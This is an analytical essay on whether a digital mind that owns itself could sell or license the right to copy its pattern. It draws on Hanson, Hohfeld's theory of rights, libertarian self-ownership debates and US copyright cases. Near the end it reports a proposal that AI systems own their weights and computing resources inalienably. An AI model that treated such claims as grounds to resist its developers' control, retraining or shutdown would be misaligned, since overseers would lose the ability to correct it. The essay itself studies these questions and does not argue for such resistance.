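# May a mind that owns itself sell or license the right to copy it?

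## What exactly would a mind be selling?

A digital mind is a mind that runs on a computer. It might be a software copy of a scanned human brain, or an artificial intelligence that developers built without copying any particular brain. Philosophers and economists have written a good deal about whether such minds would be conscious, what others would owe them and how they would affect wages. A narrower question has had little attention. Suppose a digital mind is a person and owns the information that makes it the mind it is. Owners can usually sell or license what they own, so could this mind sell a developer the right to copy it?

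In *If Uploads Come First* (1994), the economist Robin Hanson describes the brain route in some detail. He imagines that engineers learn to model individual synapses and brain cells without understanding how the whole brain thinks. They take a brain apart, record the state and connections of every unit, and run the resulting model, which Hanson calls an upload, on a computer. If the model of each unit is good enough, the upload should respond to what it sees and hears as the original brain would have. Programmers do something similar when they move old software to a new machine without understanding how it works.

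### Patterns, instances and copies

"Mind" can mean a pattern or an instance here, and a buyer might want either. A pattern is the information that determines a digital mind's memories, character and abilities, and that a computer can use to run it. An instance is one run of a pattern on particular hardware. A pattern in storage does nothing, so only an instance has plans, or experiences if digital minds have any. A pattern can have any number of instances, including none.

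The line is harder to draw for today's language models. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) distinguishes the model (an abstract function defined by an architecture and a set of numerical weights) from the physical instance (a piece of hardware running that model for a time) and the virtual instance (the model as it runs through a single conversation, on whatever hardware). The paper favours the virtual instance as the individual. If that is right, the weights alone would not be the whole pattern, since part of what such a mind remembers would be in the conversation. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) adds that digital minds are hard to count, partly because some systems have no fixed hardware and some can be transmitted, cloned or forked by their operators. Uploads are a clearer example, because everything the person remembers is in the scan.

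Copying a mind costs little because it only involves writing a file onto a second machine and starting it. Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, count quick and exact reproduction among the most basic features of software, if the hardware is available. Hardware is the main expense, and manufacturers can keep building it as long as the new minds earn enough to pay for it. A human replacement takes decades to raise and train, whereas a copy starts with everything the original has learned. Copying is commercially attractive because a developer could pay to train one worker and then run a million copies.

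Here, the original is the instance that signs an agreement and carries on, and a copy is any further instance that someone starts from its pattern. According to Hanson (2016), in *The Age of Em*, a copy begins with exactly the memories and mental habits of the original, and its experiences diverge from then on. Shulman and Bostrom leave open whether the copy is a new person or the same person running twice. Hanson also reckons that digital minds could afford to save an archive of themselves every five minutes of their own subjective time. A pattern is the state of the mind when it was saved, so it changes from one save to the next, and a buyer will care a good deal whether the price covers only last Tuesday's version or every later one as well.

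The copying right is the right to decide whether, when and how often anyone makes new instances from a pattern. A mind could sell this right, or permissions under it, only if it is a person with moral claims and owns its pattern. Without moral claims, copying it would be an ordinary matter of software. It seems natural that an upload owns her pattern, because it came out of her own head. A company that has spent a fortune building an AI will dispute that the AI owns its pattern, and *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* (Bostrom and Shulman, 2023) gives the company some support. It suggests that the economics of software might require limits on an AI instance's freedom to sell the valuable intellectual property it embodies, so that investors still have a reason to pay for training. The same argument about incentives could apply to an upload whose employer paid to train her.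 The question is clearest without such competing claims, so we will assume that the mind owns its pattern outright, with no maker, employer or creditor holding a share.

### The contract lawyer's reasons

In Hanson's essay, an uploaded contract lawyer is neutral about whether there should be more people like her, and someone offers to pay for the creation of a copy. The original keeps whatever the two cannot share (Hanson's examples are a painting, a spouse and a job), and the copy starts from scratch.

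On Hanson's account she might plausibly agree if she decided that the copy would find its own life worth living, that is, better to have had than not. She knows what the copy would want, because at the outset it wants what she wants. She also knows its trade. It could work as a contract lawyer, and she might judge its life worth living if its wages, together with the interest on whatever wealth it started with, covered some minimum standard of living. In symbols that are not Hanson's, let *w* be the copy's yearly wage, *E* its starting wealth, *r* the rate of interest and *m* the minimum. She agrees when

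*w* + *rE* ≥ *m*.

*E* can be negative, because a lender might advance the copy the price of its own brain and body. Hanson thinks the copy could still find life worth living while it repaid the loan, if wages were high enough. Suppose, for illustration, that the minimum is 30,000 a year and the copy starts 100,000 in debt at 5 per cent interest. A wage of 35,000 would pay the interest and leave the copy at the minimum, so it would need to earn more to clear the debt. The lender could be the original or anyone else, and Hanson allows for a deal closer to a joint investment, in which the lender shares more of the risk.

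Hanson then drops the assumption that the upload is neutral about having copies. She may like their company and dislike competing with them for work. Together, these preferences set the lowest expected income at which she would agree to be copied again. Uploads who reason this way would keep copying themselves until wages fell to that level.

In this story the offered money goes into making the copy, and the lawyer gets no fee. A commercial sale adds one. Hanson compares an upload thinking about a copy to a parent thinking about a child, and his lawyer does reason somewhat like a conscientious parent, because she decides based on the copy's prospects. But parents do not usually take a payment from the child's future employer. A lawyer who gains from each copy has a reason to agree that has nothing to do with how the copy's life will go, and a large enough fee could lead her to judge *w* too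 optimistically.

Hanson suggests that some families of copies might formally centralise the decision on how many copies to make, so that members are no longer free to make more themselves. They would do this because training a worker is expensive and copying one is cheap, and a family whose members all copied themselves at will would have trouble recovering the cost of the training. Hanson thus treats the decision to copy as something that one party can give up and another can hold, as a sale requires. He also assumes that without such an arrangement, a copy is as free to copy itself as the original was.

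### What the right is made of

"The right to copy" is a loose phrase. In *Some Fundamental Legal Conceptions as Applied in Judicial Reasoning* (1913), the American legal theorist Wesley Hohfeld complained that lawyers drew bad inferences because they used the word "right" for several different relations between people, and he distinguished those relations.

A person has a *claim* when somebody else owes her a duty. If a landowner has a claim that her neighbour stay off her land, the neighbour owes her a duty to stay off. A *liberty*, which Hohfeld preferred to call a privilege, is the absence of a duty. The landowner may walk on her own land because she owes nobody a duty to keep off it. A *power* is an ability to change who has which claims, duties and liberties. The landowner exercises one power when she invites the neighbour in and another when she sells the land.

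People often confuse liberties with claims. Hohfeld illustrates the difference with a shrimp salad whose owners tell a man that he may eat it if he can, but don't promise not to interfere. He wrongs nobody if he eats it, and an owner who holds the dish so tightly that he gets none doesn't wrong him either. He has a liberty to eat the salad, but no claim that the owners not interfere.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rights* (2005) uses a computer to show how the parts of ordinary ownership fit together. The owner has a liberty to use the computer and a claim that others not use it. She also has powers over that claim. She can waive it by letting a friend type, annul it by abandoning the computer, or transfer it by making the computer someone else's. Finally, she has what Hohfeld called an *immunity*, which means other people lack the power to waive, annul, or transfer her claim.

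If we replace the computer with the lawyer's pattern, she has a liberty to copy herself, a claim that nobody else copy her, powers to waive or transfer that claim, and an immunity against anyone else waiving or transferring it for her. Neither Hohfeld nor the Encyclopedia discusses copyable minds, so this application of their scheme and the division of sales that follows from it are inferences, not published positions.

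### Four different sales

An offer to buy "the right to copy you" could mean any of four deals.

| The deal | What the other party may do afterwards | What the original may still do |
|---|---|---|
| Permission for one copy | Start one further instance | Refuse a second, permit others, copy herself |
| Licence for many copies | Start instances within the terms, when and as often as it chooses | Permit others and copy herself, unless she has promised not to; withdraw the licence if it is revocable |
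| Assignment of the copying right | Copy her, license others to do so, forbid all further copying | Live and work as before, but make copies only with the buyer's permission |
| Sale of an instance | Command the person sold, and sell her on | If she sold herself, nothing without her owner's leave; if she sold a copy, whatever she could do before |

A mind that permits a developer to copy it once is granting a waiver. It lifts the developer's duty not to copy it on that occasion, and the developer gains a liberty that is used up when the new instance starts. This liberty does not oblige the mind to hand over the file, so a careful developer would ask for a contract that also gives it a claim to delivery. The permission covers only starting the instance, and gives the developer no claim to the copy's work and no power to tell the copy what to do.

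A licence for many copies lets the licensee, the party that obtains the permission, decide how many copies to make and when. How much the lawyer gives up then depends on whether she can revoke the licence. If she can revoke it at will, the developer may make copies only until she does. She might instead promise not to revoke. Hohfeld distinguishes having a power from being at liberty to use it, and his example is a landowner who has promised one man not to sell to another. The landowner can still make a valid sale, but he wrongs the man he promised. Similarly, the lawyer could still stop the copying after making her promise, but she would owe damages. In the strictest version, she has no power to revoke at all. Whether the law can produce that result was already disputed in Hohfeld's day. Langdell, an authority on contracts, had argued that an offer its maker cannot withdraw is a legal impossibility,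 and that a promise to keep one open gives the other side only a claim for damages. Hohfeld replied that someone who has paid for an option holds a power that the giver cannot extinguish, and that courts had no difficulty reaching this result. On his view, an irrevocable copying licence is at least a coherent thing to sell.

Hohfeld also distinguished legal powers from physical ones. The difference is clear with software, because revoking a licence restores the developer's duty not to run the pattern but does not delete the file. Hanson warns that an upload who lost a single copy to pirates could end up with millions of enslaved copies of itself in hidden places.

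Assignment transfers the copying right itself. In Hohfeld's analysis, transferring an interest extinguishes the owner's interest and creates a corresponding one in someone else. If a lawyer assigns her copying right, the buyer holds the claim against copying, and it applies to everyone, including her. Hanson expects uploads to travel by having one machine read out their state and another write it in, and to keep backups that someone can install if an accident destroys the running mind. Both start a new instance from the pattern. Unless the terms make an exception, the lawyer therefore needs the buyer's permission to move to new hardware or to be restored after a crash. Although she has sold none of her working time, the buyer may be able to prevent her survival by refusing permission.

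Selling an instance is a different transaction, because what is sold is a running person. If the lawyer sells herself, she makes a voluntary slavery contract, an agreement by which a competent adult becomes another's property. The buyer gains claims to her labour and obedience and the power to transfer them, and she loses the claims that protected her from force and confinement. If she sells a copy instead, and the copy is someone else, the person who becomes property has not consented. Someone could own an enslaved instance without the right to duplicate it, or be assigned control of all copying of the lawyer without owning anyone.

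In practice, people who make other people may easily come to own them. A reply to Hanson at Econlib (2016) points out that humans will at first control both which brains they copy and the copies' circumstances, so they could enslave the copies unless law or morality stops them.

What the seller gives up ranges from a single waived claim to nearly everything a person has, so an argument against selling oneself may not apply to a licence that one can cancel. The deal also affects the people the buyer makes. Even if Hanson's lawyer gives up almost nothing, the deal can create someone who owes money for their own brain. The lawyer decides on the copy's behalf by estimating a wage and asking herself whether she would accept the life. Bostrom and Shulman would rely less on one person's agreement. They write that informed consent is not a reliable safeguard, even for minds as capable as a human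 adult. In one of their examples, an unusually compliant individual copies itself into an enormous exploited underclass because there is market demand for such compliance.

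## Does full self-ownership include the power to sell copying rights?

The most direct case for letting a mind sell copying rights comes from libertarian political philosophy. Libertarians often say that each person owns herself, much as she might own a car, and that this is why nobody may use her body or her labour without her consent. Someone who takes the comparison with the car seriously could argue as follows:

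1. A person fully owns herself.
2. Full ownership includes the power to transfer what one owns.
3. A digital mind's pattern is part of what she owns in owning herself.
4. So a digital mind may transfer the right to copy her pattern.

Nobody seems to have published the argument in this form. Libertarians have long debated self-ownership and transfer for human beings, but the step from owning oneself to owning one's pattern is added here. The example of Hanson's contract lawyer didn't need that step, because we assumed that she owned her pattern outright. It is less clear whether owning herself would be enough to make the pattern hers.

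### The rights of a full owner

A precise definition comes from three left-libertarians, who believe that people fully own themselves but that land, minerals and other natural resources belong to everyone in some egalitarian way. Vallentyne, Steiner and Otsuka, in *Why Left-Libertarianism Is Not Incoherent, Indeterminate, or Irrelevant*, give the full owner of a thing five kinds of right:

- control rights over the use of the thing;
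- rights to compensation if someone uses it without permission;
- enforcement rights, to prevent violations or to extract the compensation owed for them;
- rights to transfer any of these rights by sale, rental, gift or loan;
- an immunity against losing any of them without consent.

A full self-owner has these rights over her own person. She owns herself, in their comparison, as a slave-owner owns a slave.

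In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the philosopher Robert Nozick asks of an individual "whether a free system will allow him to sell himself into slavery" and answers, "I believe that it would" (quoted in Philmore's *The Libertarian Case for Slavery*, 1982). He seems to have been uneasy about this. According to Layman, in *Nozick, Self-Ownership, and the Problem of Self-Enslavement*, he said later in life that the position had never convinced him but that he could not see how to avoid it. Vallentyne and colleagues concede that their own view makes voluntary slavery legitimate, which they call counterintuitive, but they reply that every principle has some counterintuitive implications.

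Another passage in Nozick's book is closer to a copying licence. In a 2023 guide to his work from Essential Scholars, the story is that people sell particular rights in themselves, such as the right to decide which countries they may buy goods from or whether they may take drugs. Anyone who collects a majority of the shares in a person's rights then has authority over that person. Essential Scholars complains that incautious critics read this story as a defence of selling oneself into slavery. That complaint may be fair for the story, but Nozick's answer about the free system is hard to read as anything but such a defence. A copying right would fit easily among the rights in the story, which also shows how a series of small sales could leave the seller with very little say over her own life.

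### Why a licence looks like the easier case

If a mind licenses a developer to copy her without promising exclusivity, she keeps her mind, her hardware (the nearest thing she has to a body) and her time. She can resign from her job and spend the week as she likes while the developer runs a thousand copies. Licensing therefore differs from selling herself, which would give up everything, and from taking a job, which would give up part of her day.

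Philmore's essay, which appeared under a pseudonym, helps to show how unusual a copying licence is. It presents voluntary slavery as an ordinary labour contract that lasts a lifetime instead of a day or a year, and that gives the slave security no employee has. Philmore complains that the owner of a machine may either hire it out or sell it, while a worker may only hire herself out. A copying licence would let the worker turn her skill into a lump sum without selling any of her own time. Anyone who agrees with Nozick about slavery therefore has little reason to object to the licence as far as the seller's own interests go, but the interests of the copies, who do the work, need separate consideration.

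A licence that the original can revoke also depends less on the power to transfer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Libertarianism* describes libertarians who think that a person can waive her rights over herself but cannot permanently give them away, because nobody else can control her will. A revocable licence is only a waiver, so to grant one a mind needs the control right to allow or forbid a use, which these libertarians think she has. Assigning the copying right requires the power to transfer, and granting an irrevocable licence may require it too.

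The case for that stronger power is weaker than its place on the list suggests. Vallentyne and colleagues say in a footnote that full ownership includes full transfer rights, and that they leave the issue out for brevity. Other believers in self-ownership are divided. Fried (2004) reports in *Left-Libertarianism*, a survey of the literature, that Steiner accepts a right to sell oneself into slavery while James Grunebaum, another theorist of self-ownership, rejects it. If full ownership includes the power to sell by definition, anyone who doubts that people can sell themselves will also doubt that they fully own themselves, and the argument needs a reason to think that they do. Vallentyne and colleagues give only a partial reason, which is that they find the principle simple and plausible in the abstract, and they leave a full defence for elsewhere.

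Few if any libertarians support full self-ownership, according to the Encyclopedia. A common worry is that it would forbid trivial intrusions, such as letting a harmless particle of pollution land on someone without their consent. Vallentyne and colleagues respond with a looser version, which leaves open whether an intrusion is allowed when it is very unlikely, trivial or unforeseeable, or when it brings others enormous benefits. This version might allow someone to copy an unwilling mind to avert a catastrophe. But it changes only what others may do to a mind without its consent, so a libertarian could reject the strict version for this reason and still think that a mind may sell the right to copy it.

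### Does owning oneself include owning one's pattern?

Fried, a law professor at Stanford, objects more generally that self-ownership is too indeterminate to yield particular rights, and that libertarians build into it the rights they hope to derive from it. She starts from Hohfeld's division of ownership into separate entitlements, and stresses that each one restricts somebody else. She asks whether a person who passes himself off as you by imitating your voice in a commercial has interfered with your control over your body. If he has, your right over your voice limits how he may use his own.

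She makes a similar point about *Moby Dick*. Herman Melville may own his mind, in the sense that nobody can force him to think up the novel, and he may own the paper he writes it on. Neither kind of ownership determines whether other people may publish the book without his permission one year or two hundred years later, or write a sequel.

Copying a digital mind resembles both examples. A developer who already has the file runs it on its own machines with its own electricity, much as the impersonator uses his own throat, and the original mind may not notice.

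In a 2005 reply to Fried, Vallentyne and colleagues admit that full self-ownership is indeterminate in one respect. Strengthening the victim's rights to compensation and enforcement weakens the trespasser's immunity against losing rights of his own, so there is no single strongest set of rights for everyone to have. Where nobody has trespassed, however, they think the content is clear. The owner may use her thing as long as she has permission from the owners of whatever else she uses in the process, and nobody may use her thing without her permission. For example, owning a hammer means only that one needs no further permission to use the hammer. Smashing a car with it also uses the car, which requires the car owner's consent, so the liberty to swing the hammer doesn't conflict with the car owner's claim that nobody smash the car. Fried was not persuaded and restated the charge of indeterminacy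 in a rejoinder, *Left-libertarianism, once more* (2005).

The reply works well for hammers and noses, where we already know which objects there are and who has them, but with copying that is in dispute. Vallentyne and colleagues define "use" as any way in which people can physically affect an object. If the object is the running instance, then reading out the mind's state without her permission uses her, and she may forbid it. In that case, running a file that is already on somebody else's disk has no physical effect on her, so she has no complaint. If the pattern is itself an owned object, every run uses it and needs her permission. We can't tell from the five rights which of these is correct, so Fried seems to be right on this question.

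A mind who owns only her running instance can still sell access to her state, because she can refuse to let anyone read it. She can also make the buyer promise to start no more than ten copies. But like a promise to keep a secret, this binds only the buyer. If the file leaks to a stranger, self-ownership gives her no claim against him.

The best reply on the mind's behalf is probably that a person's pattern is part of her. Self-ownership covers a human body only if the body is part of the person, and a pattern is at least as plausibly part of someone as her left foot is. But a pattern, unlike a foot, can be part of two people. When a copy starts, the pattern fixes the copy's memories and character too, so if the copy is a person, the same reasoning makes the copy an owner of the pattern. Two people cannot each have the sole right to decide whether anyone may use it. They might each control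 the versions saved after their lives diverged, but the version they share would need some other rule. So a mind's claim to exclusive control is strongest before anyone has copied her, and her first sale weakens it.

A digital mind might have other grounds for a right against copying. A stranger who runs her pattern could learn everything she has told anyone in confidence, and could put her out of work with a cheaper version of herself. These seem to be good reasons to let her refuse, but they don't by themselves show that she may also sell someone else the power to refuse, since a right meant to protect her privacy might be one that only she should hold.

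### Could she own herself and have no right to the fee?

People who sell something usually keep the money. Christman (1991), in *Self-ownership, equality, and the structure of property rights*, divides ownership into control rights and income rights, and argues that a society could preserve the essence of self-ownership while keeping people's conditions equal. Weithman's review of Christman's book quotes his definition of control rights as rights to use, possess, manage, alienate, consume and modify a thing. Income rights concern what the owner can gain by trading it. On Christman's view, a person can have all the control rights over herself without having a right to whatever the market will pay. Fried reports that Christman thinks even a confiscatory tax on earnings leaves people "fully able to plan strategies, construct projects, and pursue goals".

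Suppose a developer offers a mind a million dollars for a licence and the state takes 950,000 of it. On Christman's view, the state has not violated her self-ownership, because she still decides whether anyone copies her. He counts the power to alienate among the control rights, so she could even assign the copying right altogether. Self-ownership would then let her make the deal but give her no claim to the proceeds. The dissertation *The Theory and Practice of Self-Ownership* similarly defends permanent rights of use, exclusion and transfer over one's body and labour power, but finds that libertarians have failed to derive a right to labour income from them.

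Vallentyne and colleagues disagree about the structure of the right. They think a right to income follows from the rights of control and transfer together with the immunity. If a mind may set the terms of a transfer, and nobody may take its rights without its consent, then it may have whatever buyers will pay, as long as the deal respects the buyers' own rights. But it may still lose much of the licence fee to tax. As Fried describes Vallentyne's position, the state may tax earnings heavily if the producer made even minimal use of scarce external resources. Copies need chips and electricity, so income from copying could almost always be taxed this way.

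Fried thinks that Christman's division hides how a tax on earnings affects people's choices. The tax forces nobody to work, but people take it into account when they choose what work to do. A mind who expects to lose nearly all of the fee to tax has little financial reason to grant the licence. Although this would be a drawback in most kinds of work, it may be an advantage here, because it leaves her less tempted to misjudge how her copies will live.

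### When staying alive requires copying

A human who sold the right to clone her would not need to be cloned to go on living. But the lawyer who assigned her copying right needs the buyer's permission to change machines or recover from a crash, and she may need it even for a plain restart.

| Event | What happens to the data | Does a new instance start? |
|---|---|---|
| Backup | A second file goes into storage | Not until someone runs it |
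| Restart on the same machine | The machine loads the saved state back into memory | Yes |
| Move to new hardware | A second machine receives the state and the first erases it | Yes |
| Recovery after a crash | A new machine loads the last backup | Yes, without anything that happened since |

A restart counts as copying because it begins a new run. The mind would probably think of it as waking up, but a buyer with a broad contract could argue that it is an unlicensed copy.

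In *MAI Systems v. Peak Computer* (1993), a US federal appeals court decided a copyright dispute much like this one. Peak, a repair company, serviced computers that ran MAI's operating software. When a Peak technician switched on a customer's computer, it loaded the software from the disk into working memory. The court held that this made a copy, and that Peak infringed MAI's copyright because MAI's licences did not allow outsiders to make one. The copy would vanish when the power went off, but it lasted long enough for the technician to read the system's error log.

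Later law narrowed the decision without reversing it. In 1998 Congress allowed the owner or lessee of a machine to have it switched on for maintenance or repair, provided that the resulting copy is used for nothing else and destroyed as soon as the work ends. In *Cartoon Network v. CSC Holdings* (2008), another appeals court held that data passing through a buffer for no more than 1.2 seconds was too fleeting to count as a copy, and said that *MAI* had not settled the question for everything that enters memory. Software that stays in memory while in use can still be a copy.

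The repair exception would suit a digital mind poorly, since it lets a technician wake her for a diagnosis and then requires her destruction. An older rule suits her better: since 1980, American law has allowed the owner of a copy of a program to make further copies that are essential for using it, and to keep archival copies. By analogy, a mind who assigned her copying right but still owned her file could run it and back it up. The court in *MAI* denied this protection to MAI's customers because they held licences and did not own their copies. By the same reasoning, a mind who had sold her file and held it under licence from the buyer would not be protected.

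No legislature wrote these rules for persons, and a contract could replace them. The kind of deal matters most. Under a non-exclusive licence, the original can still copy herself, so she can do everything in the table without permission. She needs permission if she assigns the right with no exception for her upkeep, or if she grants an exclusive licence that excludes her as well as other licensees, as exclusive licences in copyright commonly do.

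A buyer in that position cannot switch her off, but he can wait for the power cut, and he can tell her that she may restart only if she works for him. Philmore dismisses John Locke's objection to slavery, arguing that Locke had in mind a master who may kill his slave and that a civilised contract for lifetime labour need not give the master that power. An assignment of copying rights could give the buyer something close to it, even though she has never agreed to work for him.

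Full self-ownership gives the mind little protection here. According to the Encyclopedia, self-ownership rules out any enforceable duty to help people in need, except duties arising from past wrongs. A buyer who refuses permission to copy the mind is using a right she sold him, so he has no enforceable duty to rescue her.

Vallentyne and colleagues add that a full self-owner must have permission to occupy the space she occupies, since otherwise she would trespass simply by standing somewhere if one person owned everything outside her body. A digital mind could ask for equivalent permission to make whatever copies she needs to keep running. But the qualification limits only what other people may own in the outside world, so it doesn't cover a mind who has sold a right of her own. A believer in full self-ownership would have to accept that the sale is valid, even if it lets the buyer decide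 whether she continues to exist, or else admit that there is something a self-owner cannot sell.

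## Can a right over oneself be handed over at all?

Some defenders of strong rights over oneself think that selling oneself is impossible, not just foolish or wrong. They argue that even after the buyer pays and the seller signs, what the contract was meant to transfer stays with the seller. If slavery contracts fail for this reason, a copying licence may still be valid, because a file can be transferred.

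### Promises that transfer nothing

In *Property Rights and the Theory of Contracts*, a chapter from *The Ethics of Liberty* published in Mises Daily, the libertarian economist Murray Rothbard argues that courts should enforce a contract only when breaking it amounts to theft. Suppose Smith gives Jones $1,000 today in exchange for $1,100 in a year. If Jones doesn't pay, he keeps money that belongs to Smith. But if A promises to marry B and then backs out, A has taken nothing of B's, so a court should not force A to marry, or even to pay for the wedding preparations.

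Rothbard thinks a slavery contract is like a promise to marry. In his example, a man promises to obey every order of the Jones Corporation for the rest of his life. The man can hand over his shoes, his house or his money because someone else can take control of them, but nobody else can take control of his will. He has therefore transferred no title, and he may leave whenever he changes his mind without compensating the corporation for the service it expected. If it paid him $1,000,000 in advance, however, he must return the money with interest, because it paid on condition that he served.

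An employer who wants more protection can ask for a performance bond. Rothbard describes an actor whose absence would cost a theatre $10,000. The actor might agree in advance to pay $20,000 if he doesn't appear, and courts should enforce that agreement because a person can transfer money but not his will.

The law professor Randy Barnett (1986), in *Contract Remedies and Inalienable Rights*, reaches a similar position by asking what a court should order when someone breaks a contract. The court can order her to pay money (damages) or to do what she promised (specific performance). Barnett argues that specific performance should be the usual remedy, except when the promise was to perform a personal service. American courts already make this exception. *The Argument for Self-Help Specific Performance* explains that the Restatement of Contracts, a standard summary of American contract law, rules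 out ordering someone to perform a personal service, which leaves a sports club with few options when a player refuses to play.

The economist Walter Block (2003) quotes Barnett's reasons at length in *Toward a Libertarian Theory of Inalienability* in order to attack them. Barnett's main reason is that a right to control something cannot pass to another person if the control itself cannot. Suppose A agrees to obey B, permits B to use force if she disobeys, and later withdraws her consent. She can still control her body and resist, so Barnett holds that she still has the right to resist and that B cannot also have a right to overcome her resistance. She can transfer money, however, so on this reading an enforceable contract for services gives B a right to a payment if A doesn't perform.

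### Why a person is not a shovel

In *Inalienable Rights*, Ellerman acknowledges that he wrote Philmore's defence of lifetime labour contracts as a spoof. He says he wanted to show that the usual objections to voluntary slavery were superficial, and so to revive an older, deeper one.

That older objection concerns responsibility. In a blog post also called *Inalienable Rights*, Ellerman compares a person with a shovel. Someone who rents a shovel decides how to use it and is solely responsible for the results. A person who rents or sells herself cannot hand over her own actions. At most she can cooperate by doing what the buyer tells her, and she then shares responsibility for the results. A slavery contract gives her the legal role of a tool, which she cannot fulfil because she remains a person. A court that counts her obedience as fulfilment relies on a fiction. American courts dropped that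 fiction whenever a slave broke the law. Ellerman quotes an Alabama court that regarded slaves as things in civil matters and as persons when they committed crimes.

Ellerman finds the clearest early statement of the argument in Francis Hutcheson, an eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher. Hutcheson called a right alienable only if its transfer "can be made effectually" and if some interest of society or of individuals may often require it. Ellerman thinks the argument also rules out ordinary employment, since nobody can transfer an hour of her actions any more than a lifetime of them. Hutcheson did not draw this conclusion, and listed our right to our labours among the alienable ones. Rothbard and Barnett can also accept ordinary employment, because they object to holding workers who want to leave, and most employees can quit.

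### Can a right move without the ability?

Block, who like Nozick would allow slavery contracts, thinks that a person doesn't fully own what he cannot sell. He imagines a poor man whose child will die without a million-dollar treatment. A rich man will pay for it if the father becomes his slave, but not if the father can run away the next day under police protection. A law that makes the father's liberty inalienable therefore stops him from saving his child, whom he values more than his liberty.

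This shows that inalienability can be harmful. Block has a better argument against the claim that the sale is impossible, based on the difference between rights and abilities. A sleeping person can do much less to defend herself than a waking one, but she has the same right not to be attacked. Similarly, someone who sells a car and keeps a spare key can still drive it, though she no longer has any right to.

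Barnett could reply that the buyer of a car can drive it, whereas the buyer of a person can't operate her will. But Block thinks her will doesn't matter, because the slave owner is buying a right to use force against a body. He borrows an example from another libertarian, Stephan Kinsella, who notes that a convicted criminal still has a will and that most people think a jailer may confine him. If a jailer can have a right to confine an unwilling person, it is hard to see why her having a will should make such a right impossible to sell. Kinsella opposes slavery contracts for a different reason. He thinks that someone who signs one has attacked nobody, and so may withdraw her consent.

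Ellerman's point about responsibility holds up better. Block suggests that a hit man could sell his responsibility to a mob boss who agrees to bear the penalty. But he admits in a footnote that if the boss runs away, the hit man must bear the penalty himself, and so has failed to sell his responsibility. The arrangement is closer to insurance. This admission doesn't defeat Block's argument, because the contract he defends entitles the master to give only orders that respect other people's rights. A slave could then remain responsible for any crimes while owing obedience in everything else.

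The claim that nobody can sell herself is thus seriously doubtful, and libertarians have not settled it. *Thoughts on Walter Block on Voluntary Slavery* (2022) lists articles by Block from 1969 to his 2023 rejoinder to Kinsella. *Voluntary Slavery* (Frederick 2014) takes the middle position that a person's moral right to direct her own life is alienable for a time.

### What the seller hands over

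Rothbard, Barnett, Ellerman and Block were writing about human beings, and no author has turned up who applies their arguments to a copying licence. The application that follows is therefore an inference. Suppose that Hanson's contract lawyer signs an agreement with a developer for $1,000,000, with four clauses:

1. She will deliver her pattern as saved on the day of signing.
2. The developer may start up to 1,000 copies from it.
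3. She will deliver a new save every year for ten years.
4. Every copy will work for the developer for ten years.

The first two clauses raise no difficulty about transfer. Once the file is on the developer's machine, the developer can start a copy even if the lawyer is asleep or objects, because nothing further depends on her will. If she takes the money and keeps the file, a court can send an officer to collect the disk without requiring any service from her. Barnett mentions that French law at the time distinguished obligations to convey something from obligations to do something, and granted specific performance of the former as a matter of right. Delivering a file looks like conveying something. The arrangement also passes Ellerman's test, since the developer decides whether to start a copy and is responsible for starting it, and the law treats the lawyer throughout as a person who has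 sold access to a file.

Whether she can later withdraw her permission may depend on the wording. Rothbard thinks that "I hereby give you $10,000" transfers the money, whereas "I promise to give you $10,000 in one year" transfers nothing and isn't legally binding. By the same reasoning, a lawyer who hereby grants permission for 1,000 copies has transferred something, if permission to copy can be owned. If she has only promised not to withdraw her permission, she may still withdraw it, but she must return any money the developer paid on that condition.

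The third clause is harder, because it requires the lawyer to let someone read out her running state years from now, when she may object. Rothbard would probably treat this as a promise about her own mind and body, so she could refuse and give back part of the fee. Barnett's argument from ability helps less. It protects A because she can still resist, but a digital mind cannot resist while her host has her hardware paused. If her rights depended on her abilities, she would lose those rights whenever someone paused her. Barnett denies that might makes right, but this case favours Block's view that rights and abilities are separate.

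Another of Barnett's arguments fits the third clause better. As Block reports it, Barnett accepts that a person can physically hand over her heart, but thinks her continuing duty to herself prevents her from giving anyone a right to it that would still hold if she changed her mind. Like an organ, the lawyer's pattern can be extracted and used elsewhere, although she loses no part of her body when someone copies it. On Barnett's argument, then, she might refuse next year's save and pay damages, while the developer keeps the saves already delivered. Block replies that libertarians recognise no duties to oneself. Anyone who agrees with him will need another reason for letting her refuse.

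If the lawyer assigns her copying right altogether, the buyer can actually decide whether anyone restarts her after a crash, so the transfer is possible even though her life may depend on that right. But Barnett holds that a contract is unenforceable if the seller gives away so much external property that she could not survive on the rest. If we extend this to copying, a mind could assign the right to make new workers from her pattern but would keep the permissions she needs to restart, change machines and recover from a backup.

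*Against Coercion* (2026) proposes that an AI should own its weights and the computing resources it needs to exist, and that these property rights should be inalienable in the same sense as a human's right to bodily integrity. The paper regards such rights as a precondition for a lasting settlement between humans and AI systems, so its case doesn't depend on transfer being impossible. People can consent to surgery without giving up their right to bodily integrity, and they can withdraw that consent before the operation. If the comparison with the body holds here, the proposal would forbid a mind to transfer the right to copy it but may allow a licence that the mind can revoke.

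### What the copies keep

If the copy is a new person, the fourth clause fails on all of these views. The file gives the developer a mind as willing to work as the lawyer was on the day it was saved, but no control over what that mind later decides.

On Rothbard's theory, the clause is a promise about someone's future will and transfers no title. Barnett's argument applies even more directly. It holds that the buyer of an animal, which can also refuse orders, gets only as much control as the seller had. Nobody can sell a horse that will cuddle up in bed unless she has such a horse. The lawyer cannot make a running copy do anything, so she has no control over it to sell.

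Ellerman would argue that the copy remains responsible for what it does. If the developer tells it to forge a signature and it complies, both have committed forgery, so the copy has not become the developer's tool. Ellerman also objects to employment, so he would reject even a contract in which the copy agrees to work for wages. The developer would have to run the business with the copies as partners, which would make the licence much less profitable.

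Even Block would have to strike out the clause. He quotes Locke's principle that nobody can transfer to another more power than he has in himself, and adds that he could not sell a car he had no right to. The lawyer never owned the copy, so she cannot sell its obedience. But Block would allow the copy to sell itself once it was running.

The copy will remember signing, which complicates the claim that it is a new person. *Uploading Brain into Computer* (2018) asks whether an emulation is legally responsible for fulfilling a contract that "it had no part in signing". Someone might answer that the emulation did have a part, because it is the person who signed. Even then, Rothbard and Barnett would let the copy stop working, because the lawyer could not give up her own right to stop. Block would hold people to their own slavery contracts, so if the copy counts as the lawyer, he might hold it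 to hers. He would have an opera singer with laryngitis forced onto the stage unless her contract provided for payment instead.

The developer can still protect itself by having the lawyer post a bond. Suppose she forfeits $2,000 for every copy that quits within a year. If 100 of the 1,000 quit, she loses $200,000. Rothbard should accept this arrangement, because it transfers only the lawyer's money and leaves each copy free to quit. The bond also gives her a reason not to exaggerate how willing her copies will be.

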